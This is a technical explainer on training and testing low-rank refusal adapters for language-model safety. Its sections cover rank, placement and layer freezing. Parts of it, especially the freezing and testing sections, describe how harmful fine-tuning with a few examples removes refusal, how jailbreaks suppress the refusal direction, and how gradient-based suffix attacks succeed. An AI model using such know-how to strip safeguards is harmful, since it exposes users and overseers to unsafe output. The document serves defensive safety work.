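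The DPO adapter allowed nearly four times as many successful attacks as the supervised adapter. DPO also did worse on the other models. On Llama 3.1 8B, attack success was 11.15% with DPO and 0.45% with supervised training, and on Mistral 7B it was 40.00% and 7.15%. The DPO adapters did slightly better on some tests of general ability, but on Qwen2.5-7B their advantage on MATH-500 was only 1.4 points.

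Mou and colleagues found that DPO changed the weights much less than supervised training did, which fits its weaker protection and milder side effects. But the amount of training may also matter. In the full fine-tuning runs, they gave supervised training three epochs and DPO one, at the same learning rate (the size of each training step). A DPO adapter with more training or a higher learning rate might do better. On present evidence, a developer should start with supervised training and use DPO only after tuning its settings separately.

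A third option is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a scoring rule rewards the safe ones. *SAVeR²* uses it after supervised training on safety reasoning. Thinking Machines' 2025 study *LoRA Without Regret* found that rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics. The study attributes this to how little information reinforcement learning supplies, roughly one bit for each answer the model writes. The same argument should apply to safety rewards, but the study did not test them.

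Developers can also add new refusal data over time. Mou and colleagues split the 15 kinds of jailbreak into three groups and trained on one group after another. The attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 40.05% to 32.55% after the first group, 21.70% after the second and 14.55% after the third, while general ability barely changed. The final rate is almost twice the 7.80% from training on all 15 kinds at once, so a developer who has kept the old data should consider retraining on everything when new attacks appear.

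### Scale and learning rate

Changing an adapter's rank may also change how fast it learns, which can make it hard to separate the effect of rank from the effect of learning speed. The multiplier α/r in the adapter formula is meant to prevent this. BA is a sum of r rank-1 pieces, and the expected change to each piece is the same at the first training step. Dividing the sum by r gives an average, whose expected size doesn't depend on the number of pieces. Thinking Machines confirmed that learning curves for different ranks were almost identical early in training when α was fixed at 32. Over longer runs, the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512, though it was lower at rank 1.

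This only works if α stays fixed. According to *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), many developers instead set α equal to r or 2r, which keeps the multiplier at 1 or 2 whatever the rank. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, found that the best learning rate is then proportional to 1/√r if A starts random and B starts at zero, as is usual. Raising the rank from 4 to 16 therefore means halving the learning rate. A developer who sets α = 2r and uses one learning rate for every rank will set it too high for the high-rank adapters or too low for the low-rank ones.

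Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for adapters was about ten times that for full fine-tuning, and perhaps fifteen times in very short runs. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) attributes the difference to setting α too low. In its experiments, the best α was 256 or more when the learning rate was typical of full fine-tuning.

These findings affect how to interpret the two main studies of refusal adapters. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for both full fine-tuning and adapters, with α = 16 for the adapters. By the tenfold rule, their full fine-tuning was much more aggressive than their adapter training, which may account for some of the difference in lost reasoning. Mou and colleagues used 10⁻⁵ for adapters and 10⁻⁶ for full fine-tuning, which matches the rule. They chose the lower rate because higher ones made fully fine-tuned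 models forget. Full fine-tuning still did far more damage than the adapter, so learning rate alone does not explain the advantage of adapters.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Refusals usually become more common as training continues, but over-refusal and loss of ability can also increase. A developer should therefore save a checkpoint (a copy of the adapter) after each epoch and test every one. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest training loss is risky because, if the training data contains only refusals, the loss keeps falling as the model learns to refuse everything.

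Xue and Mirzasoleiman plotted each checkpoint by its safety and reasoning scores, and compared settings by their Pareto frontiers. A checkpoint is on the frontier if no other is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Suppose one checkpoint gives harmful answers to 3% of requests and solves half of the mathematics problems. If a second gives harmful answers to 1% and also solves half, the first is not on the frontier. If the second solves only 40%, it does not rule out the first, and choosing between them requires judging how much ability the extra safety is worth.

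Frontiers tend to overstate the performance of whichever method has more checkpoints, because each checkpoint is another chance to score well by luck. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained adapters for ten epochs and full models for five, so the adapters had twice as many chances. They also drew the frontiers from the benchmark scores themselves. A developer who selects a checkpoint this way needs a fresh set of questions to measure its performance.

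### Rank 1 and higher ranks

Xue and Mirzasoleiman used that procedure to train rank-1 adapters on three reasoning models. DeepSeek had made these by training two Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion weights, and a Llama model with 8 billion on the output of its R1 model. The adapted models were about as safe as the fully fine-tuned ones and kept most of their original reasoning ability, as measured on four sets of mathematics, science and coding problems. The 14-billion-weight model scored slightly lower on both coding sets, and the Llama model scored slightly lower on AIME, a mathematics competition. The 7-billion-weight model's reasoning improved slightly.

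The researchers then varied the rank on the 14-billion-parameter model. Rank 1 gave the best balance of safety and reasoning on AIME and close to the best on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. This is good evidence that rank 1 is enough for plain refusal on this model, but weaker evidence that higher ranks are worse. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so even with eight sampled answers to each, a few problems can change the order of the ranks. The researchers also used the same learning rate for every rank, and Thinking Machines' results suggest that a low rate suits rank 1 better than it suits higher ranks.

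Full fine-tuning changed the same model in far more directions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured this with the stable rank, also called the intrinsic dimension:

intdim(M) = ‖M‖_F² / ‖M‖₂²

Any matrix can be broken down into independent directions, each with a strength called its singular value. The stable rank is the sum of the squares of all the strengths divided by the square of the largest. A matrix with 100 equally strong directions has a stable rank of 100. Adding one direction ten times as strong as each of those lowers the stable rank to (100 + 100)/100 = 2, because that direction accounts for half the sum of squares. For most layers of the 14-billion-parameter model, the weight change from full fine-tuning had a stable rank between about 40 and 100.

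A rank-1 adapter achieved similar safety, so most of those directions can't have been necessary for refusal. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that the unnecessary changes damaged reasoning.

Mou and colleagues tested ranks 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 and found only slight differences. The highest ranks weakened safety somewhat, and the lowest reduced general ability slightly more. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, rank 16 gave the best result, with attack success falling from 29.55% to 6.10% and the MATH-500 score from 74.8 to 71.0.

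Xue and Mirzasoleiman's 14-billion-parameter model has the same architecture, so the difference between rank 1 and rank 16 most likely comes from the data. Recognising a harmful request hidden in any of 15 kinds of jailbreak is harder than recognising a plain one, and may need more directions. Mou and colleagues didn't report any rank below 4, so their results don't show how much worse rank 1 would have been. At the upper end, *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) used rank 128 for a more demanding kind of refusal training.

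### Two theorems about rank

Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue mathematically that too low a rank should harm safety and too high a rank should harm other skills. They replace the language model with a single matrix W that has to perform a base task, such as reasoning, and a safety task. Training starts from Θ_base, the matrix that performs the base task perfectly. Θ_safe is the matrix that performs the safety task perfectly. They scale both tasks so that a matrix of zeros, which has learned nothing, has the same loss C on each.

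The first theorem is about too little rank. If d_safe is the intrinsic dimension of Θ_safe, an adapter of rank r is left with

safety loss ≥ C (1 − r/d_safe)

whenever r is below d_safe. The reason is that r directions can capture at most r times the square of the largest singular value. With d_safe = 40 and r = 8, the adapter can remove at most 8/40 of the loss, so at least 80% remains. Longer training or better data would not help.

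This also lets us check the stable ranks from full fine-tuning. If refusal needed a change of intrinsic dimension 40, a rank-1 adapter could remove at most 2.5% of the loss. Rank-1 adapters work well in practice, so, as far as the theorem applies to real models, refusal must need a much simpler change than the one full fine-tuning makes.

The second theorem is about too much rank. Let r_safe be the ordinary rank of Θ_safe, meaning the number of directions with any strength at all, and let d_base be the intrinsic dimension of Θ_base. If r is at least r_safe, then

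base-task loss ≤ C (r − r_safe)/d_base

plus a term small enough to ignore. Suppose refusal needs one direction and a developer picks rank 8, so seven ranks are surplus. If the base skill has an intrinsic dimension of 118.5, the loss is at most 7/118.5, or about 6% of C. If its dimension is 15.5, the limit is 7/15.5, or about 45%. A skill spread over many directions loses little when an adapter disturbs a few of them.

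In this model, an adapter with more rank than it needs to fit Θ_safe damages the base task. The inputs for the safety task include a little noise, and the weights that serve the base task respond to that noise, so deleting them slightly lowers the safety loss. Once the adapter has fitted Θ_safe, each surplus rank deletes the strongest remaining direction of Θ_base. Full fine-tuning has no limit on rank, so it deletes all of these directions and the model forgets the base task completely.

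The proofs rest on strong assumptions:

- The model is linear and has one matrix, whereas a transformer has many matrices with nonlinear steps in between.
- The two tasks read from input directions at right angles to each other. Real harmful and harmless requests share words, grammar and subject matter.
- Training starts from a perfect solution to the base task and continues until it reaches the lowest possible safety loss, with unlimited data. In practice, developers stop early and choose a checkpoint.
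- The noise is weak, and fitting even the weakest direction of Θ_safe lowers the loss more than deleting the strongest direction of Θ_base would.

The loss in the theorems is also a squared prediction error, so "80% of the loss" doesn't mean that 80% of attacks would succeed.

In Mou and colleagues' experiments, the lowest ranks reduced ability slightly more and the highest gave slightly weaker safety, whereas the theorems imply that too low a rank should weaken safety and too high a rank should reduce ability. The differences were small, and because all ranks used the same learning rate, they could reflect how far each adapter got in training. Even so, the theorems are better at explaining why an adapter can leave the model's other skills intact than at predicting which of two nearby ranks will do better.

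### Do safety updates avoid the model's other skills?

Mou and colleagues explain the same advantage with geometry. They break down the adapter's update, and separately the original weight matrix, into the input directions that each responds to most. If V_Δ holds the update's main directions and V₀ holds the original matrix's, the two don't interfere when

V_Δᵀ V₀ ≈ 0

This means that every direction in one set is nearly at right angles to every direction in the other, so an input that strongly activates the original matrix would hardly activate the adapter. They compared the top eight directions of each and found that the largest similarity was typically below 0.1 for adapters and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

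However, much of this may be due to chance. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a typical similarity of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. The largest of the 64 similarities between two random sets of eight directions would be about 0.04, and the largest across all the matrices in a model would be about 0.06. A figure below 0.1 is therefore close to what an adapter with random input directions would give. An adapter's input directions do start out random, because A is initialised randomly. Chen and colleagues show that with this initialisation, as the rank grows, most of the learning happens in B while A stays close to where it began.

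The measurement also covers only the eight strongest directions of a matrix that has thousands. An adapter could avoid those eight and still interfere with weaker directions that a particular skill depends on.

Other evidence is harder to attribute to chance. Mou and colleagues trained adapters on finance and on code in the same way and found more overlap with the original directions, along with more damage to general ability. If random starting directions explained everything, the three kinds of adapter should have looked alike. The team's measurements of the model's internal activations on 400 harmless and jailbreak prompts are direct evidence that the adapter responds selectively, whatever the reason. Compared with full fine-tuning, training the adapter moved the activations less on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks, even though it changed the weights more in most layers.

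Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested the geometric explanation by taking rank-4 adapters for the 14-billion-parameter model and removing the part of each update that overlapped with the 64 strongest directions of the original weights. This weakened safety, so they scaled up the remainder by as much as a quarter. The best version beat the ordinary adapter on AIME, GPQA and one coding test, but did slightly worse on another coding test. If overlap with the strongest directions were the main cause of lost reasoning, removing it should have helped more consistently. For now, low overlap is only a possible explanation, and developers still need to measure the loss of ability directly.

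### The conflict over instruction-tuned models

The two studies had different results on instruction-tuned models without reasoning training. Xue and Mirzasoleiman got a poor balance between safety and usefulness on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and conclude that adapters work especially well for reasoning models. Mou and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models and got good results on all four, which had 7 to 14 billion weights.

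Xue and Mirzasoleiman use the second theorem to explain their failure. They argue that following instructions is a skill of low intrinsic dimension, so surplus rank damages it more than it damages reasoning. But the theorem bounds only the damage from surplus rank. If refusal needs one direction, a rank-1 adapter has no surplus, and the predicted damage is close to zero however low the dimension of the base skill. Any harm at rank 1 would then need a cause outside the theorem, such as overlap between the two tasks.

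Several other differences could explain the conflict. The most obvious is model size, since Mou and colleagues' smallest models had more than four times as many weights. A small model may represent harmfulness too poorly for an adapter to refuse only harmful requests. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's standard training recipe also has a learning rate five times as high as Mou and colleagues', runs for ten epochs, and uses data in which every answer is much the same. Each of these could encourage indiscriminate refusal.

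The studies also protected different skills. For the small model, Xue and Mirzasoleiman looked at instruction following. Mou and colleagues mostly tested knowledge, mathematics and coding, which may be spread over many directions even in a model without reasoning training. Their one test of open-ended conversation, MT-Bench, gives mixed evidence on whether instruction following is more fragile than these skills. The supervised adapter lowered the MT-Bench score by 0.1% on Qwen2.5-7B, 1.6% on Llama 3.1 8B and 5.3% on Mistral 7B. Mistral's MMLU score fell by 6.1%, so its conversation did not suffer more than its knowledge.

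Mou and colleagues' results refute the general claim that refusal adapters fail on instruction-tuned models, but they don't show that an adapter will work on a model with 1.5 billion weights. To separate the possible causes, someone would have to train small and large models from one family on the same data and run the same tests on both, including one for over-refusal. Until then, a developer with a small model should assume the balance could be poor and test for it early.

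### How to sweep rank

A sweep is a set of training runs that differ in one or two settings. For a refusal adapter, six ranks (1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32) cover the range in which both studies found their best results. The data, the adapted matrices, the batch size (the number of examples in each training step) and the number of epochs should stay the same in every run. Thinking Machines found that large batches sometimes hurt adapters more than full fine-tuning and that a higher rank doesn't help, so a small batch such as 32 is a sensible choice.

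The sweep has to vary the learning rate as well as the rank. A developer can fix α at 32 and try four learning rates at each rank, each two or three times the one before, centred on about ten times the rate that suits full fine-tuning. If the best learning rate at any rank is the highest or lowest tried, the range needs extending. Six ranks and four learning rates make 24 runs. Repeating the best setting for each rank with two more random seeds adds 12 runs and shows how much the results vary between seeds.

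Every checkpoint then needs three scores from validation data kept apart from the final test:

- the attack success rate, on both plain requests and jailbreaks
- the over-refusal rate, on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones
- the loss of ability on the tasks that the model is meant to perform, counting refusals separately from wrong answers

The original model should take the same tests, and so should a fully fine-tuned one where the developer can afford it.

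In a rank sweep with only a few hundred test prompts, many ranks will look equally good. StrongREJECT has 310 questions, and an adapter that passes all of them could still have a true failure rate of about 1%. A developer needs roughly 2,300 prompts per adapter to have an 80% chance of telling a 1% attack success rate from a 2% rate.

Before looking at the results, the developer should set limits on over-refusal and lost ability. The best checkpoint is the one with the lowest attack success rate among those within the limits. The natural choice of rank is the lowest that meets the same limits and has an attack success rate within chance variation of the best. A low rank leaves less room for side effects, but the developer may have reason to choose a higher one if it does better in later tests with stronger attacks. The developer then runs one final test of the chosen adapter on prompts that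 were not used to select it.

If attack success keeps falling as the rank rises, the behaviour probably needs more directions than the low ranks provide, and the sweep should continue past 32. If the training loss falls as the rank rises but attack success on new prompts doesn't, the adapter is using the extra capacity to memorise the training examples. If attack success levels off above the target at every rank, the developer should look for kinds of attack that are missing from the training data.

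## Choosing which layers and matrices to adapt

After choosing a rank, a developer still has to decide which layers and matrices to adapt. Adapting fewer matrices can reduce side effects, but an adapter in the wrong place may not make the model refuse reliably.

### How a placement test works

A placement test compares the safety, over-refusal and loss of ability of several adapters trained on the same data but applied to different sets of matrices. The adapters should have the same number of parameters. Otherwise, one could do better simply because it is larger.

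Matrices differ in shape, so adapters of equal rank can have different numbers of parameters. In Qwen2.5-14B, a rank-1 adapter has 32,768 parameters per layer on the four attention matrices and 56,832 on the three MLP matrices. A fair comparison would be rank 7 on attention against rank 4 on the MLP, which gives 229,376 and 227,328 parameters per layer. The attention adapter then has the higher rank, which could also affect the result, so an equal-rank run is a useful check.

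Comparing placements at a single learning rate can also mislead, because an adapter on more matrices changes the model more with each step and may look better or worse only because it is further along in training. Thinking Machines therefore tried several learning rates for every placement. On Llama 3.1 8B, a rank-256 adapter on attention alone (0.25 billion parameters) learned less well than a rank-128 adapter on the MLP alone (0.24 billion). Adapting both gave no further benefit over adapting the MLP alone.

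Those experiments tested instruction following and reasoning. Fomenko and colleagues, cited in *PLoP* (2025), recommend the opposite order, starting with attention and adding the MLP later. They also found that the best placement varies considerably with the model and the task, so a developer needs to test placements on refusal itself.

### Placement tests for refusal

Xue and Mirzasoleiman ran such tests on their 14-billion-parameter reasoning model with the Qwen2.5-14B architecture. They used only rank-1 adapters and compared the Pareto frontiers of safety and reasoning over ten epochs.

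Adapting the MLP alone gave much the same frontier as adapting the MLP and attention together, even though the combined adapter had 58% more parameters. If more capacity had been needed, the combined adapter should have done better.

They then adapted one MLP matrix at a time. The gate, up and down projections each need 18,944 parameters per layer at rank 1, so they could be compared fairly without adjustment. The up projection did best. It often matched the full MLP and beat it on both coding tests, with a third of the parameters. The gate projection did worse, and the down projection was noticeably worse.

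Xue and Mirzasoleiman leave the reason open, but the structure of the block suggests one for the down projection. For an input x, the block computes

W_down [ s(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x) ]

where s is a smooth switching function and ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. A rank-1 adapter on W_down can only add one fixed pattern to the block's output, at varying strength. A rank-1 adapter on W_up also adds one fixed pattern, but the gate then strengthens or weakens each entry depending on the input, so the final effect can differ between a harmful request and a coding problem. This can't be the whole explanation, because an adapter on the gate also has an effect that varies with the input, and it did worse than one on the up projection.

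In the last test, the researchers adapted the up projections in only 16 of the model's 48 layers and varied which 16. Adapting layers 17 to 32 matched adapting all 48 on AIME and GPQA, and was slightly behind on the two coding tests. Layers 5 to 20 and layers 25 to 40 both gave a noticeably worse balance of safety and reasoning. The three blocks were the same size, so the difference between them must come from position. The small gap on coding could come from size, because the 48-layer adapter had three times as many parameters. A rank-3 adapter on layers 17 to 32 would have had as many parameters as the 48-layer adapter, but the researchers didn't report one.

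The middle block also shared layers 17 to 20 with the early block and layers 25 to 32 with the late one, so only layers 21 to 24 were unique to it. Those four layers may be the important ones, or the adapter may need to span the whole middle of the model. A test with smaller blocks could show which is true.

All of these results come from one model at one rank, tested on plain refusal without jailbreaks. Xue and Mirzasoleiman showed that adapting attention adds little once the MLP has an adapter, but they left adapting attention alone for future work, so it might still be enough for refusal.

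### Storage in attention and MLP adapters

Tan and colleagues trained three adapters of about 37,000 parameters each on their 2.2-million-parameter model and measured how many bits of random text each could store. A rank-5 adapter on the MLP stored 3.06 bits per parameter, a rank-3 adapter on both the MLP and attention stored 2.99, and a rank-8 adapter on attention stored 2.03. The MLP adapter stored about 1.5 times as much as the attention adapter.

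The gap was larger on Qwen2.5-0.5B. A rank-1 MLP adapter with 415,000 parameters stored 2.27 bits per parameter, while a rank-3 attention adapter with 406,000 stored 0.53, less than a quarter as much. Some of this gap may reflect slow training, since the Qwen runs lasted only 16,000 steps. On the small model, the MLP's advantage shrank from 1.9 times at 16,000 steps to 1.5 times at 256,000. At a higher learning rate on Qwen, the attention adapter stored nothing.

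Tan and colleagues suggest that an MLP adapter stores more because it directly changes the internal state at the position where the model makes a prediction. An attention adapter acts through averages over earlier positions.

These capacity results are only indirect evidence about refusal, because a refusal adapter can use distinctions the base model already makes instead of storing each example separately. Storage is unlikely to be the limit, since even the attention adapter on Qwen held about 215,000 bits, far more than plain refusal needs. The results are a reason to try the MLP first, but they don't show that an attention adapter would make refusal less reliable.

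### Adapting only a few layers

Some methods adapt only a few layers from the start. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026) describes one called SafeReAct, which relies on the paper's finding that reasoning training masks a model's refusal behaviour without deleting it.

They first make a safer copy of the model by removing weights that matter for reasoning but not for a second set of safety data. The copy reasons badly but refuses more. They then train rank-16 adapters on every fifth layer of the original model (layers 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 in the 8-billion-parameter version). Training makes the activations on harmful prompts resemble those of the safer copy, which also gets a reminder not to produce harmful content. A second term keeps the activations on reasoning examples close to the original model's. At step t of T, the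 loss is

α(1 − t/2T) L_align + α(t/2T) L_retain

Here α sets the overall strength of the loss and is unrelated to the α that scales an adapter. Training begins with all the weight on safety and ends with equal weight on safety and reasoning.

Li and colleagues compared SafeReAct with two other ways of training adapters. Circuit Breaker, which disrupts the model's activations on harmful prompts, used the same adapter settings and layers as SafeReAct. For SafeChain, the dataset of safe answers with reasoning, they trained rank-16 adapters on every linear matrix. The table gives the share of harmful answers on JailbreakBench.

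| Model | Original | Circuit Breaker | SafeChain | SafeReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 33% | 2% | 27% | 0% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 45% | 47% | 8% | 1% |
| OpenThinker 7B | 43% | 41% | 9% | 0% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 23% | 17% | 7% | 0% |

SafeReAct lowered MATH-500 scores by 1 or 2 points, while SafeChain lowered them by 9 to 15. Refusals of harmless prompts rose by at most 2 points in the models Li and colleagues checked.

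Adapters on about six layers can therefore be enough. But Circuit Breaker used the same layers and failed on three of the four models, so good placement doesn't make up for a poor training objective. Li and colleagues didn't test other sets of layers. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used the same 14-billion-parameter model, and adapters worked on it both in a continuous middle block and at regular intervals.

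*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) varied which layers it adapted in the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B. Its method builds an adapter's directions from internal features linked to safety. The share of safe answers was 95.4% with layer 5, 95.4% with layer 15 and 96.2% with layer 20, but 92.4% with all 26 layers. The paper concludes that middle and deep layers are better than shallow ones, but the differences between single layers are too small to be convincing. The larger drop from using every layer suggests that more layers can hurt when some of them contribute mostly noise.

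### Measuring where a model's safety sits

Training an adapter for every possible placement takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for measurements that could narrow the choice. One approach is to weaken or strengthen a single layer and count how many refusals the model gives. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) did this for each layer from the 11th onwards. The number of refusals changed most at layer 13 in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and at layer 18 in Qwen2.5, so a developer who changes base models can't simply reuse the layer numbers.

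Another approach is to look for layers where the model distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones that sound alarming. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, plotted both kinds for Llama 2 7B. The two groups were separate in the plot for layer 13 but overlapped increasingly in deeper layers. It might therefore be harder to train an adapter in those deeper layers to refuse only the harmful prompts. However, the plots compress thousands of dimensions into a few, so groups that overlap in them could still be separate in the model.

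Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, measured individual matrices. For each matrix, they recorded its outputs on 128 harmful requests paired with refusals and broke these outputs down into independent directions with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on. Direction i accounts for a share p_i of the total:

p_i = σ_i² / Σ_j σ_j²

The entropy of the first r directions is

H_r = −Σ_{i≤r} p_i log p_i

They kept the fewest directions whose combined entropy exceeded a chosen fraction of the total. If a matrix needs few directions to exceed that fraction, they describe its safety information as densely encoded.

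On Llama 3.1 8B, the density varied widely. At layer 15, with the fraction set to 0.9, the shares of directions kept for the query and value projections differed by more than 30 percentage points. The densest matrix was the query projection in shallow layers and the attention output projection in deep ones.

Zhou and colleagues used these measurements to repair models that had lost their safety. They trained a copy of the safe model on 500 harmful answers, took the difference between the two models' weights, kept only the part that lay in the selected directions, and added this to the damaged model. In one test, on a Llama model trained to classify news, the repair raised refusals of harmful requests from 4% to 100% and lowered accuracy from 86% to 85%. Adding the whole difference, as an earlier method did, gave 51% refusals and 69% accuracy.

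The density measure is less useful for placing an adapter. It pointed to attention matrices, while Xue and Mirzasoleiman got good results from the up projection alone, although on a different model. It is also computed from outputs that contain everything else the model does with a harmful request, such as processing its grammar. Entropy may also not show when one direction dominates. If one of four directions accounts for 97% of the total and the others for 1% each, reaching 90% of the entropy takes all four directions, just as it would if they were equal.

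### Freezing layers and where the damage moved

If refusal depends on particular layers, a provider might hope to protect it by freezing those layers when customers fine-tune the model. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this on six safety-trained models: Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and 13B, Qwen2.5 14B and Yi 1.5 9B. They attacked each model with rank-16 adapters on the attention matrices, trained on 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. They ran each attack with three random seeds.

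One experiment ran the original and the attacked model side by side on the same text to find where the damage was. At one chosen layer, it replaced the attacked model's internal state with the original's, and repeated this for every token the attacked model wrote. If the attacked model then refused, its later layers could still produce a refusal from an undamaged state.

Refusal returned abruptly once the state was replaced at a deep enough layer. In Llama, after training on 100 harmful examples, replacing the state at layer 12 restored refusal on at most 5% of harmful requests, compared with 77% to 91% at layer 15. In the other models, this jump came between about halfway and four-fifths of the way through the network.

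Lee and colleagues then froze every layer up to roughly this point and repeated the attack on the layers above. After training on 100 harmful examples, the partly frozen models refused at most 3% of harmful requests, compared with over 90% before the attack. An automatic judge did rate their answers as less harmful than those from models attacked without freezing. On OLMo 2 13B, the share rated unsafe fell from around 90% to between 23% and 63%. Some answers that didn't count as refusals only repeated the request and called it illegal.

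Freezing early layers could protect refusal well against smaller attacks. After training on five harmful examples, Llama refused 91% to 96% of harmful requests when the first 18 layers were frozen, and at most 5% when none were. The protection held at ten examples but collapsed by 25. With a customer dataset of 100 examples, five of them harmful, the frozen model refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests and still learned the customer's task. With 15 harmful examples, it refused at most 14%. A provider could use freezing against accidental contamination, but not against an attacker who chooses the data.

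When freezing failed, the researchers looked for the damage again. These are the results for Llama, whose 32 layers they number from 0.

| Frozen layers | Layer at which refusal returned |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| 0–5 | 15 |
| 0–11 | 15 or 18 |
| 0–17 | 27 or 28 |
| 0–23 | 29 or 30 |
| 0–27 | 30 or above |

In Llama, freezing only the early layers hardly changed the attack, but extending the frozen block to cover layer 15 moved the damage much deeper. The damage also moved above the frozen block in the other five models, usually by two to four layers and by as many as nine in Qwen. With these layers frozen, the attack on Llama changed the weights less in total, but it changed each unfrozen matrix about 1.6 times as much as the attack without freezing did.

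An attack could also succeed by changing only the layers at one end of the network. When Lee and colleagues allowed changes only to the bottom four layers, refusal fell to 32% or less on all six models. When they allowed changes only to the top four, refusal fell to 16% or less on five models, but OLMo 2 13B still refused 57% to 69% of the time.

The study has limits. Replacing the state at one layer shows how far up the damage could reach, but not every place where it started. All the attacks used one source of harmful data, and the full series of frozen blocks was tested only on Llama. The refusals came from the models' original training, not from a safety adapter.

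The best layers for installing refusal may not be the only ones where later training can weaken it. If a safety adapter is in the middle layers, a later task adapter in the layers above or below could still weaken refusal, so keeping the two adapters on separate layers is not enough to protect the safety behaviour.

### A procedure for choosing placement

For a new base model, a developer can work from a broad placement to a narrow one:

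1. Train an adapter on all three MLP matrices in every layer, using the rank and learning-rate sweep for refusal. If this misses the safety target, add attention before trying anything narrower.
2. Compare it with adapters on the up projection alone and on attention alone. Raise the rank of the smaller ones until all three have about the same number of parameters.
3. Take the best set of matrices and try it on the early, middle and late thirds of the network, then on every fifth layer. Again, match the parameter counts.
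4. Vary the learning rate and the random seed for each placement, as in the rank sweep.
5. Choose the narrowest placement whose safety is within chance variation of the best and which stays within the limits on over-refusal and lost ability.

Measurements that take little compute can shorten the third step. A developer might weaken one layer at a time and count refusals, or calculate how large a gradient the training data produces for each matrix at the start of training, as *Rethinking Adapter Placement* (2026) proposes. These measurements can suggest which layers to try first, but they should not replace results from a trained adapter.

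Changing the training method means testing the choice of layers again. *LARA* (2026) studied a related type of adapter and found that supervised training worked better with adapters at several depths, whereas preference training worked just as well with a single adapter in a middle layer.

A placement is probably wrong if attack success stays high after the developer has raised the rank and tuned the learning rate, while another placement of the same size lowers it. Another bad sign is over-refusal that rises as fast as refusal of harmful requests, because the adapter may be producing refusals at a point where it can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. If one placement reduces reasoning or coding ability more than another at the same level of safety, it is probably interfering with weights that those skills depend on. If the ranking of placements changes from seed to seed,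 the test hasn't found a real difference between them, and the developer can choose the smaller adapter.

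## Testing the adapter with hostile prompts and changed running conditions

After choosing a rank and placement, a developer should put the adapter through harder tests than those used to make the choice. These tests should use new prompts, first with the model running as it did in training and then as it will run for users.

### Direct requests, unseen jailbreaks and adaptive attacks

The developer starts by sending direct harmful requests to the model, with and without the adapter. If the model refuses much more often with the adapter, the adapter can produce plain refusals on that base model.

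This result is weak evidence about jailbreaks. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong tested models on 200 harmful requests, directly and through six kinds of jailbreak. Gemma 2 9B, with only its original safety training, gave harmful answers to 1.5% of the direct requests, but to 82% when a jailbreak disguised the requests by rearranging their words.

Jailbreaks seem to work by suppressing a signal that direct requests trigger. All six kinds weakened the model's activation along the refusal direction, by as much as 83%. To test whether this weakening caused the jailbreaks to succeed, Coalson and Hong used a version of Gemma 2 9B given augmented refusal training, which teaches a model to switch to a refusal after it has started a harmful answer. The rearranging attack still worked 82% of the time. When they restored activation along the refusal direction as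 the model wrote, the attack's success rate fell to 0%, while adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80%. Direct requests leave the signal intact, so testing with them alone doesn't measure how easily an attacker could suppress it.

The second test therefore uses jailbreaks that were absent from training. The developer should hold back whole kinds of jailbreak, because a new request that uses a familiar kind is a much weaker test. In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) trained two rank-16 adapters on plain harmful requests and then tested them with jailbreaks. The adapted models gave harmful answers to at most 1.5% of direct requests in any running condition. With a role-play jailbreak, the worst rates were 15.5% and 23.3%, compared with 72.1% for the model without an adapter. Plain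 refusal training therefore generalised only partly to this jailbreak.

The third test is an adaptive attack, in which a person or program keeps revising a prompt based on how the model responds. The attack has to target the model with the adapter loaded, since prompts tuned to the base model may fail just because the weights have changed. After augmented refusal training, Qwen2.5-14B gave no harmful answers to direct requests, human-written jailbreaks or prompts with rearranged words. But an attack that used the model's gradients to search for an effective suffix succeeded 43% of the time.

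Passing an adaptive test shows only that a particular attack failed within a particular budget, so the developer should report the budget with the result. Coalson and Hong tried random variations of each request on a version of Llama 2 7B that they had trained to resist jailbreaks. The attack succeeded on 8.4% of requests within 1,200 tries and on 14% within 7,200.

### Harmless look-alikes and ordinary ability

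The fourth test uses harmless requests that sound harmful, for which ordinary requests are a poor substitute. After augmented refusal training, Llama 3 8B still answered 96.8% of ordinary requests, but its compliance on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, had fallen from 98% to 26%. The model would have looked excellent on the attack tests alone, where the average attack success rate was only 2.2%.

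Azizi and colleagues combine the two kinds of error in a single number, the refusal gap:

gap = P(refuse | harmful) − P(refuse | harmless)

The gap is zero both for a model that refuses everything and for one that refuses nothing, so the developer should also put harmless requests inside the jailbreaks. With the role-play jailbreak, Azizi and colleagues' two adapters refused 38% and 54% of harmless requests at the normal setting, up from 13% without an adapter. Some of their resistance to that jailbreak was therefore indiscriminate.

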